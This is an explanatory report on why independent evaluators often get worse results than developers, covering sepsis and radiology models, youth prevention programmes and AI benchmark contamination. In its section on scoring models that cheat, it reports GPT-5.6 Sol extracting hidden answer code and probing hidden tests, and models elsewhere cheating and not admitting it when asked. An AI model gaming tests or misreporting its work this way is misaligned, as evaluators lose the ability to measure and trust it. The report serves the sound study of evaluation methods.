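With 20 adjustable numbers and 200 patients, the error is $0.9\sigma^2$ on the outcomes used to fit the model and $1.1\sigma^2$ on new outcomes, which is 22% larger. The formula assumes that the new patients have the same characteristics as the old ones. The difference is usually larger for patients from another hospital.

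Developers guard against overfitting by holding back some data for testing. This works less well if they repeatedly test on that data and keep whatever scores best, as has happened in metric learning.

Leakage, a different fault, lets a model use information during the test that would be unavailable or useless in real life. A model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays will do well on the test if only the sickest patients are X-rayed with a portable scanner and the model learns to recognise the scanner. The most serious form of leakage for language models is contamination, in which their training data includes test questions.

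The remedy in medicine is external validation, testing the model on people or places that its developer didn't use to build it. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the disease than to a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

### The Epic sepsis model

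The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors must treat quickly. Epic Systems, whose software runs in more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays in the university's own hospitals. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Since chance is 0.5, the model's margin over chance was about 50% to 60% smaller than Epic's figures implied. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

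The gap came from differences in how sepsis was defined and which scores were counted, as well as from new patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition.

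The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors had already recognized it. Because of this leakage, a prediction may be accurate but come too late to help.

Michigan's result is one of several from outside tests of the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives their range as 0.47 to 0.83. The best equals Epic's highest figure, and the worst is below chance. A hospital could not have known beforehand which result it would get.

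Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study.

| | Epic's own figures | Four outside health systems |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second version | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

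On average, the outsiders' results for the second version were slightly better than Epic's. Epic's results came from three hospital sites, and two of its employees shared them in a video meeting. So the gap between a developer's results and independent ones can close, even when the evaluators include people who had embarrassed the developer before.

The new result is less independent of the developer's choices than it seems. Each health system adjusted the model to its own past patients before switching it on, so the model was tested on new patients from a system it had already been adjusted to. Wong and colleagues can't say how it would perform without that step. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also explains that Epic trained the second version on an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues graded both versions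 by Sepsis-3, which favors the second, much as a school test favors pupils who studied its content. Finally, doctors could see the second version's alerts. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, that order could help classify the patient as septic and so make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the second version.

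They also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count wasn't yet available. This excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues set the alert level so that the model would catch 60% of the remaining cases, or only about 42% of all cases.

A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. At that alert level, between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to look into 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83 when Wong and colleagues scored each prediction separately instead of each visit as a whole.

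In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Radiology algorithms in other hospitals

Epic's first model lost more performance on outside data than most models do. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that read medical images, all with results on both the original data and outside data. Performance fell on the outside data for 70 of them, by at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 42 and by at least 0.10 for 21. None of the study features the reviewers examined predicted the size of the fall. A second review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could make the same comparison in 77 studies and found an average loss of 6%, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

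Part of any such fall probably occurs because the original result was lucky, since researchers are more likely to publish an algorithm that did well on their own data. The reviews may also understate the problem, because a team whose algorithm failed on outside data may not publish the failure. Yu and colleagues warn that the occasional improvement on outside data may be misleading, since those data may have leaked into training or may not be representative.

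More recent results are mixed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, covers just six studies and reports mostly small losses. The AUC of a model that distinguishes Covid from influenza on chest scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and that of a commercial product for prostate cancer fell from 0.95 to 0.91. A model for finding multiple sclerosis in brain scans scored 0.93 on outside data when its training had included artificially generated images, but 0.84 when it had not, so developers can reduce the loss. Six studies are too few to show that the field has improved since 2022. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, also from 2025, reports larger losses. It tested several models on images from two other sources, and their scores fell by 0.12 on average.

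### New versions of old AI tests

AI researchers can build a new test the same way as an old one and check whether models score as well on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to rank image-recognition models. Critics suspected that researchers had gradually overfitted their models to ImageNet, because they kept the designs that scored best on the same test images.

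Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Models that had gained a point on the old test gained more than a point on the new one. Overfitting would have made the newest models lose the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and that the progress was real even though the scores were too high.

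Language models face the more direct danger of contamination. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the questions, answers those correctly with probability $q$, and answers unfamiliar questions correctly with probability $p$, its score is too high by

$$c\,(q-p)$$

If $c$ is 20% and $q$ is 95%, a weak model that can solve 30% of unfamiliar questions gains 13 points, while a strong one that can solve 90% gains only 1.

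In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models' scores fell little or not at all. Scores tended to fall more for models that could more readily reproduce GSM8K's text, which suggests that the drops came partly from contamination (test problems appearing in the training data) and not only from the new problems being harder.

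By 2024 the best models could solve nearly all problems of this kind, so by the formula above even heavy contamination would hardly have shown in their scores. Their GSM1k results therefore don't establish that they were clean. The results are good evidence that these models could really do school mathematics, but weaker evidence about how they would fare on a contaminated test that they found hard.

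### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became such a test. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having engineers check the tasks in an earlier benchmark, and for about a year and a half developers routinely quoted scores on it when launching models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked others to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

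The first is that many tasks were broken. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a specific function name. Others checked for fixes for several problems when the task described only one.

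That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them honestly and the other tasks were all sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a better model would have had almost no room to score higher honestly.

The second reason is contamination, since the tasks come from public software projects whose original repairs are also public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on every task. A second model checked whether GPT-5's prompts had revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three tested models could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number.

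A model can pass a broken test by using memorized information that the task leaves out. One task required a setting with a specific name, which the instructions didn't give. The written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned that a later release of the software had introduced a setting with that name, and the model added it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If memorization explains all 31, it added 6.2 points to the model's benchmark score, slightly more than the 6.0-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months.

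OpenAI did not measure how much contamination raised each model's score, and the 6.2 points are only a rough guide. A model that recites a repair under persistent questioning must have seen it in training, but it might have solved the task anyway. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark, and a company may be glad to retire a test that no longer makes its products look good. However, the evidence counts against OpenAI's own model as much as its rivals' models, and anyone can check the faulty tests because they are public.

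Independent evaluators could not have fixed this by running the benchmark themselves, because a model trained on the answers can reproduce them whoever runs the test. A third-party score would be as inflated as the developer's, so the evaluator gap would be zero. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it checked models for memorized answers to that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI also wants more benchmarks with privately written tasks. Those are harder to contaminate but also harder for outsiders to inspect, which matters because engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tasks.

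### New data or a new evaluator

An outsider who gets a worse result on new data has changed two things at once. Let $D$ be the developer's result on its own data, $I$ the outsider's result on new data, and $D_{\text{new}}$ the result the developer would have got on the new data. Then

$$D - I = (D - D_{\text{new}}) + (D_{\text{new}} - I)$$

The first bracket is the loss from new data and the second is the loss from a new evaluator. To separate these losses, a study must change either the data or the evaluator, but not both.

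In each of the ImageNet and GSM1k studies, one team ran the same models on the old test and the new one. The same is true of the breast-imaging study, and its team included a developer of one of the models, so an outsider's hostility or lack of skill can't explain the loss of 0.12 that the team reported.

*External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent (2015)* comes closest to measuring the effects of new data and a new evaluator separately. It followed 127 new models for predicting patients' risk. Only 32 had been externally validated, and only 22 by entirely different researchers. The median AUC fell by 0.04 when the validating team included some of the original authors and by 0.05 when it didn't. These two medians come from different sets of tests, and with so few models a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. Taken literally, they would mean that new data caused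 four-fifths of the loss and the new evaluator one-fifth.

A much larger collection of 1,846 external validations of models for heart disease and stroke suggests a bigger role for the evaluator. It measures loss as a percentage of the model's advantage over chance. The median loss was 4% on patient groups closely related to the original ones and 17% on distantly related groups, so the choice of data matters a great deal. But the loss was also about 10 percentage points smaller when the original authors reported the validation in the original paper than when unconnected researchers published it separately. For a typical model with an AUC of 0.77, that is a difference of about 0.03 in AUC.

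Selective reporting probably accounts for some of those 10 points, since developers whose model fails on new patients may never publish the result. Developers may also pick new patients who resemble the old ones in ways that a reviewer can't see. Both practices would make the evaluator's effect on the testing itself look larger than it is.

| Test on new data | Loss | Did the evaluator change too? |
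|---|---|---|
| ImageNet re-creation | 11 to 14 points | No |
| GSM1k | Up to 8 points, and little for the strongest models | No |
| Breast-imaging models | 0.12 AUC on average | No, a developer took part |
| Risk models, some original authors | 0.04 AUC (median) | Partly |
| Risk models, different authors | 0.05 AUC (median) | Yes |
| Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan | 0.13 to 0.20 AUC | Yes, and so did the definition of sepsis |
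| Radiology algorithms reviewed by Yu and colleagues | At least 0.05 for about half | The review doesn't separate the two |

The opposite design uses the same test data and changes only the evaluator. Epoch AI did this with GPQA-Diamond, and its scores matched the developers'. The match shows that the developers did not misreport their scores on this benchmark, but if the questions were in their models' training data, both sets of scores would be too high by the same amount.

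## Whether developers deliver better or outsiders test worse

An outsider's result can be lower than a developer's because the developer exaggerated, or because the outsider ran the product badly. The criminologist Manuel Eisner set out both explanations in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*. The "cynical view", as Eisner calls it, is that developers bias the analysis in favour of their own programme, whether or not they realise it. The "high fidelity view" is that developers get better results because they make sure staff deliver the programme as designed.

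On either view, a council that buys a parenting course without the developer's own team should expect something like the outsider's result. But the right response to a disappointing result depends on the cause. More training and supervision could recover the larger effect if the course was poorly delivered, but would waste money if the larger effect was only a product of bias.

Let $E(f)$ be a programme's true effect when staff deliver it with fidelity $f$, and let $b$ be the evaluator's bias, with the subscripts $D$ and $I$ for the developer and the independent evaluator. Then

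$$D - I = \big[E(f_D) - E(f_I)\big] + (b_D - b_I)$$

The high fidelity view attributes the gap to the first bracket, while the cynical view attributes it to a positive $b_D$. A negative $b_I$, meaning that outsiders are biased against the programme, could also produce the gap.

### Four programmes with conflicting results

Eisner's examples were four programmes for young people or their parents. In all four, developers had reported success and outsiders had found much less.

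Reconnecting Youth is a class of 90 sessions for American pupils at risk of dropping out of school. *A Lifespan Developmental-Stage Approach to Tobacco and Other Drug Abuse Prevention* reports an 18% improvement in grades, 54% less hard drug use and 32% less perceived stress in an early trial. That trial did not assign pupils at random, and many more pupils refused to join the programme than the comparison group, so those who took part may have been keener to change. Outside evaluators later found that the programme increased harmful behaviour, and that it did more harm where staff followed it more closely. This is hard to reconcile with the high fidelity view. A likelier explanation is that bringing high-risk teenagers together led them to encourage one another's harmful behaviour.

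Project ALERT, a course against drug use, fits the high fidelity view better. Its developers randomised schools, had teachers give the lessons, and found that fewer pupils took up cigarettes or marijuana, but found no effect on alcohol. Outsiders tested the course with leaders hired through a state education service and found no effect on any of the three. In a second analysis, the same outsiders found that the course reduced cigarette and marijuana use in groups whose adult leaders were conscientious, sociable and confident. However, they published this after the null main result, and testing enough leader traits may produce a link by chance.

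The other two examples were the Olweus anti-bullying programme, for which outsiders again found much smaller effects than the developer did, and Triple P, a system of parenting courses. Eisner chose the four examples to illustrate the problem and acknowledged that many programmes have done well in independent trials.

### The case for fidelity

The Nurse–Family Partnership is an American programme in which nurses visit low-income mothers during pregnancy and their children's first years. Its developer, replying to Eisner in the same journal, accepted that self-interest affects research but argued that the quality of delivery matters at least as much. A review of more than 500 prevention studies had found effects two to three times as large in well-implemented programmes as in poorly implemented ones.

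A difference of that size could explain the whole gap in education, where developers' effects were 1.7 times as large as independent ones. If good delivery multiplies a programme's effect by 2.5, the ratio would be 1.7 with all of the developers' trials well run and only 31% of the independent ones. That is possible, but it assumes a big difference in competence between the two groups.

The multiplier is also uncertain because nobody randomly assigned sites to good or bad delivery. A well-managed school probably delivers any programme better, and its pupils may also be better prepared to benefit. If developers ran many of the well-implemented trials, the multiplier already includes any bias in their results.

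The nurse programme's developer also argued that outsiders can test a programme too early. The first trial began in 1977. The team then took four years to raise $7 million from nine funders for a second, and half the nurses left midway through that trial for better-paid jobs. The team turned down an early government invitation to spread a diluted version, and waited 20 years before offering the programme outside research. An outsider who tested the programme in those years might have ended it while its developers were still improving it.

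The problem with this argument is that a developer can always find something to improve. By 2009 the programme was running in 350 American counties, but the team was still refining it and leaving others to decide when to hold an independent American trial.

A disappointing trial doesn't always end a programme. After a British trial of the nurse visits had disappointing results, the people running the programme began adapting it. In one British city, schools kept a course in social and emotional skills for another three years after a trial had found no effect, partly because teachers and pupils liked it. The nurse-visit trial can't settle the dispute about fidelity either, because British mothers already had free care from midwives and health visitors.

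### Triple P

The longest argument has been about Triple P, an Australian parenting program that ranges from a television series to intensive sessions with individual families. *How evidence-based is an 'evidence-based parenting program'?* (Wilson, Rush and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 33 studies of it, 32 of which had an author affiliated with Triple P. Across 23 trials, mothers in the Triple P groups rated their children's behaviour 0.61 SD better than mothers in the comparison groups did. Fathers' ratings were 0.42 SD better, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.87.

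Most of the comparison families were on a waiting list, and the mothers knew whether they had taken the course. The two studies that compared Triple P with another active treatment found no difference. Wilson and colleagues also found that 25 of the 33 papers contained at least one non-significant result, but only four abstracts mentioned anything negative. They couldn't compare insiders with outsiders because only one study was unaffiliated with the developer.

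Triple P's founder, Matthew Sanders, and his colleagues objected in *A commentary on evidenced-based parenting programs* (Sanders, Pickering and colleagues, 2012) that the review had pooled very different treatments and overlooked much of the independent research. Of the 140 outcome studies they counted, 43% had no author from the University of Queensland, which owns Triple P. They added that an independent evaluation can mislead if its staff deliver the programme badly, and that one of the reviewers had co-written another parenting programme.

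Researchers at other universities can have a financial interest too, so the later dispute was about who counted as independent. Sanders, Kirby and colleagues (2014), in *The Triple P-Positive Parenting Program*, counted the developer as involved in a study if the developer had taken part in it or advised on its design or delivery. Studies with developer involvement found modestly larger effects, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for other features of the studies. Wilson, Marryat and Thompson, in *Innovation, research integrity, and change*, instead sorted the published trials by known financial interest. The median effect on children's behaviour was 0.55 SD in 34 papers whose authors had such an interest and 0.00 SD in five whose authors did not.

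Four of the five trials found effects below 0.12 SD, compared with only three of the 34 papers with a financial interest. The fifth trial found an effect of 0.76 SD, and five trials is a small sample. A standard rank test gives a probability of about 2% that chance alone would produce so large a difference.

Causes other than bias remain possible. Two of the five independent trials tested a brief version of Triple P for use in primary care. A third offered the course to families in general, and most of their children had little room to improve. The affiliated trials, by contrast, had relied heavily on parents who answered media advertisements. Adjusting for such differences is reasonable, but it can hide a developer's influence if developers choose settings where their product will do best.

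Researchers can sort trials by financial interest only if they know about it. Wilson and colleagues cite a check of 134 articles on four programmes. All the articles had authors with a known financial interest, but in 92 of them the disclosure was missing, incomplete or partly misleading. Only 11% of the Triple P articles had an adequate disclosure.

Outsiders have also disagreed about a single trial of Triple P. A team that included Sanders randomly assigned 18 counties in South Carolina to get the full system or carry on as usual, and reported large effects on child maltreatment. *The Triple P System* (2018), a review by an evidence-rating site, judged the trial well conducted and put the reductions at 13% to 33%, but noted the small number of counties. Eisner (2014) gave seven reasons to be sceptical in *The South Carolina Triple P System Population Trial to Prevent Child Maltreatment*.

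Wilson and colleagues objected that maltreatment reports had risen in the comparison counties but had not fallen in the Triple P counties. The programme may still have worked by preventing a similar rise. But each group had only nine counties, so an unrelated change in a few comparison counties could have produced the same pattern.

### Outsiders who are biased against success

In *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, Sherman and Strang (2009) objected that Eisner looked for bias only in developers and only in favour of success. They argued that an outsider might enjoy discrediting a respected programme or expect a negative result to attract more attention. An outsider who depends on a government department for future work might instead be biased towards finding success.

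Their example of bias against success is an experiment on police patrols in Kansas City. Robbery was substantially lower where there were more patrols, but the experiment covered only 15 patrol areas, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. The evaluators concluded that patrols had no effect on crime, which misled criminologists for almost two decades, until a trial with 110 crime hot spots found that patrols did have an effect. The evaluators could have made this mistake without being hostile, since people often take "not significant" to mean "no effect".

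Sherman and Strang also gave an example in which the developers' results were worse. They designed 12 randomised trials of restorative justice conferences, in which offenders typically meet their victims to discuss the crime. They analysed the four trials in Canberra themselves, and outsiders analysed seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis.

| Trials | Analysts | Effect on reconvictions (SD) | 95% interval |
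|---|---|---|---|
| Four in Canberra | Developers | 0.00 | −0.16 to 0.16 |
| Seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis | Outsiders | −0.19 | −0.29 to −0.09 |

A negative number means fewer reconvictions, so the outsiders' results are more favourable to the programme. The difference is 0.19 SD and its margin is also 0.19 SD, from √(0.16² + 0.10²), so it is at the edge of what chance could produce. The trials differed in other ways too. In Canberra the conferences replaced prosecution, while most of the British ones were added to it. The Canberra police kept changing their leaders, and Aboriginal offenders there reacted very badly to the conferences.

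It is also doubtful that Sherman and Strang were the developers in Canberra. They described themselves as independent evaluators at the time, although they trained the police and pressed them to refer more cases. If they count as independent, Canberra is no longer an example of a developer getting worse results than an outsider. Sherman and Strang admit this uncertainty and use it to argue that reviewers can't reliably sort researchers into developers and outsiders, because published reports hardly ever describe this kind of involvement.

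The British trials are more useful for separating Eisner's two views, because Sherman and Strang ran the conferences and a team at Sheffield University evaluated them. Offenders assigned to conferences had 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials, so a programme run by its developers still looked effective when outsiders did the analysis. But the developers influenced that analysis. The Sheffield team's draft reported whether offenders were reconvicted at all. Sherman suggested also counting how often they were reconvicted and combining the trials, which produced a significant result, although none of the seven trials was significant separately.

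Sherman and Strang list other practices that can hide a real success, such as delaying publication of good results, or analysing everyone assigned to a programme without reporting how many took part. Analysing everyone is standard practice because it keeps the groups comparable. But if a programme improves outcomes by 0.20 SD for those who take part, and only 60% do, the measured effect will be 0.12 SD.

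Even evaluators with no stake in the product can get different results. *Choose a not-for-profit research organisation for a lower effect size?* (Styles, 2017) compared two groups that evaluate programmes for the Education Endowment Foundation. The median effect was 0.11 SD in eight trials by the research organisation where Styles works and 0.17 SD in seven trials by a university team. This difference of 0.06 SD is almost as large as the gap of about 0.07 SD between developers and outsiders in education. But the two groups tested different programmes, and with so few trials the difference could easily be due to chance.

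### Measuring fidelity and bias together

To distinguish the two explanations, a trial would have to vary who delivers the programme separately from who analyses the data. A funder could randomly assign some schools to the developer's own trainers, some to ordinary trainers and some to no programme. The developer and an outsider would then each analyse all the data, following plans registered beforehand. Comparing schools' results under the two kinds of trainer would show how much delivery matters, and comparing the two analyses would show how much the analyst matters. The second analysis would cost little because it would use the same data.

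None of the trials described above did all of this, but some researchers have measured fidelity within an independent trial. Eisner and Nagin compared parents who had completed all four units of Triple P with parents who had not taken it, matched on 54 characteristics recorded at the start. They found no consistent effect on parenting or on children's behaviour. Parents who finish a course are usually more motivated than others, which should have made the programme look better. The null result is therefore fairly strong evidence that poor attendance was not the problem, though it doesn't rule out poor teaching. Eisner is also not neutral, because he co-ran one of the independent Triple P trials and has publicly defended the cynical view as a possibility.

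The evidence on multisystemic therapy, an intensive treatment for young offenders and their families, is mixed. According to *Efficacy of multisystemic therapy in youths aged 10–17 with severe antisocial behaviour*, in one four-site trial the sites with the lowest fidelity had the worst outcomes. A Swedish trial had lower fidelity than other trials and found no benefit over ordinary services, but its poor outcomes were not clearly associated with fidelity.

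In the 300 trials of programmes for individuals, effects tended to be larger when the evaluator was more involved in running the programme, but 42 evaluations in policing showed no such tendency. The policing result is evidence against both views, since both predict larger effects when the evaluator is more involved.

Proponents of the high fidelity view often diagnose poor delivery only after a trial has failed. Kumpfer, Scheier and Brown (2018) examined five replications of a family programme and blamed failures on problems such as the wrong dose, poorly trained staff and too little cultural sensitivity. They may be right, but a critic could find such faults in almost any trial. Their explanation would be more convincing if evaluators set a minimum standard of delivery in advance and recorded whether each site met it before anyone saw the outcomes.

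### Elicitation as the AI version of fidelity

The same dispute arises when an outsider gets a lower score from an AI model than its developer did. The developer may have tuned its set-up to the benchmark, or the outsider may have failed to elicit everything the model can do. Epoch AI's figures for SWE-bench Verified showed that the scaffold affects the score most.

On a simple test, the wording of the prompt matters much less. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, varying the prompt and how random the model's answers were. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but they varied by a similar amount when it repeated the test without changing anything.

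Outsiders can also get lower scores because of the interface they use to access the model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when testers use its newer interface instead of the standard one that most companies support. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its model scores 23 percentage points higher through its own interface than through the standard one on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated user. An outsider who chose the standard interface to treat all models alike would put MiniMax's model at a large disadvantage.

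Models with downloadable weights run on many companies' servers, and Epoch AI found that the choice of company affected the scores of every model it tested. Some companies cut answers short or refused requests when they were busy. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if the request still failed. Under that rule, a model that can answer 80% of the questions would score 72% if one request in ten never got through. For its own published benchmark results, Epoch AI normally keeps retrying until no requests fail.

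These faults are worst just after a release, when hosting companies are still fixing bugs and outsiders are hurrying to publish, so an early independent score can be too low. Early trials of school programmes can give low results for much the same reason, but testers can correct an AI score in weeks instead of years.

AI evaluators can test the two explanations more easily than criminologists can, because anyone with the developer's scaffold can run an exact copy of it. If using it raises the outsider's score to the developer's level, the difference in scaffolds caused the gap. The outsider can then try the developer's scaffold on new tasks of the same kind. If it still beats the standard scaffold by as much, the developer is better at elicitation. If the advantage disappears, the developer probably tuned the scaffold to the benchmark.

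The score that matters to a buyer depends on whether the scaffold comes with the product. A school rarely gets the developer's best trainers, but a programmer who uses Claude Code gets Anthropic's own scaffold. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products like Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do.

### How to score a model that cheats

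Outsiders also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task, and on another it planted code in its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

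| How METR scored attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. One reason is that METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

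Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those four attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, at it under the second and within it under the third.

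METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the work done as instructed. But it understates a model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly and took a shortcut because one was available. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data on several of METR's most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

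Evaluators also define cheating differently. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task disallows. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, explains that a model can cheat in this sense without breaking any stated rule, because the evaluator's intent is what counts. If a model finds a published solution online when nobody has forbidden it to search, it has cheated by CAISI's definition but may not have by METR's.

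Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, where the model finds the answer during the test, from grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. They searched CAISI's old records and found that models had succeeded by looking up answers in at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On CAISI's own test of attacks on known software flaws, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of attempts, usually by crashing the server instead of exploiting the flaw. Rates this low would hardly change a model's score, so the problem METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol is far from universal.

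The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested attempted to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026). Evaluators therefore have to search the records of each attempt. Those who search more carefully will find more cheating and, under METR's usual rule of counting such attempts as failures, report a lower score. A developer who never looked would count the same attempts as successes, so the outsider's score would be lower because the outsider had tested the model better.

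The evaluator can also affect how often models cheat. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the instructions have this effect, so two outsiders who apply the same scoring rule may still get different results. Hamin and Edelman recommend stating the rules clearly in the prompt and closing the loopholes. Rerunning the repaired tasks would also show whether the model could have solved them honestly, which a scoring rule can't show.

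METR's usual rule gives the lowest estimate of what the model can do, which makes it easier to support a claim that the model is not dangerous. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, it based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

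## How large the gap is for claims about AI capability

The evaluator gap should be much easier to measure for an AI model than for a school programme, because two testers can run the same model on the same questions in the same week, without recruiting pupils or training teachers. But two parties rarely publish scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Developers seldom commission third-party evaluations themselves, and only 8 of the 40 technical reports that Türkoğlu examined include one.

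In the available matched scores, the average gap ranges from about 1 to 5 points, depending on who matched them and which benchmarks they used.

### Eight models on one science test

The most careful comparison covers GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question science test. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the model's published score with the score it measured itself. The models were released between 2023 and 2025.

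| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
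| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The average gap is 1.1 points without the last row and 0.7 points with it. The last row doesn't belong in the average because Mistral had not published a GPQA score. Epoch AI instead used a figure from another outside evaluator, which Mistral had endorsed.

Epoch AI tested each gap separately, counting it as significant if it was more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. None was, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. But these tests are weak because the standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so each test could detect only a gap of about 4 to 6 points or more, and a developer could have added 3 points to its score without failing.

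Taken together, the seven genuine self-reports suggest that developers' GPQA scores probably run slightly high. Six of the seven gaps are positive, and the 95% interval for the average gap, based on how much the gaps vary, is 0.2 to 2.1 points. However, seven models is a small sample, and the interval includes zero when Mistral's row is restored.

The standard errors are probably also too large for judging these gaps. An error of 2 or 3 points is about what one would expect from chance in which 198 questions ended up in the test. But the developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, so that chance affects both scores similarly and mostly cancels out of the gap. The remaining error comes from variation between runs, which evaluators usually reduce by averaging 8 to 32 runs of GPQA-Diamond. Because that error is smaller, a gap like Llama 4 Maverick's 2.8 points might not be due to chance.

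Even so, 1.1 points is very little. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer who ran the test twice and reported the better score would gain about that much from luck, on average.

GPQA-Diamond is also close to the best case for agreement, because scores on it hardly depend on the scaffold. Epoch AI warns that its result may not carry over to other benchmarks.

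### A bigger sample with looser matching

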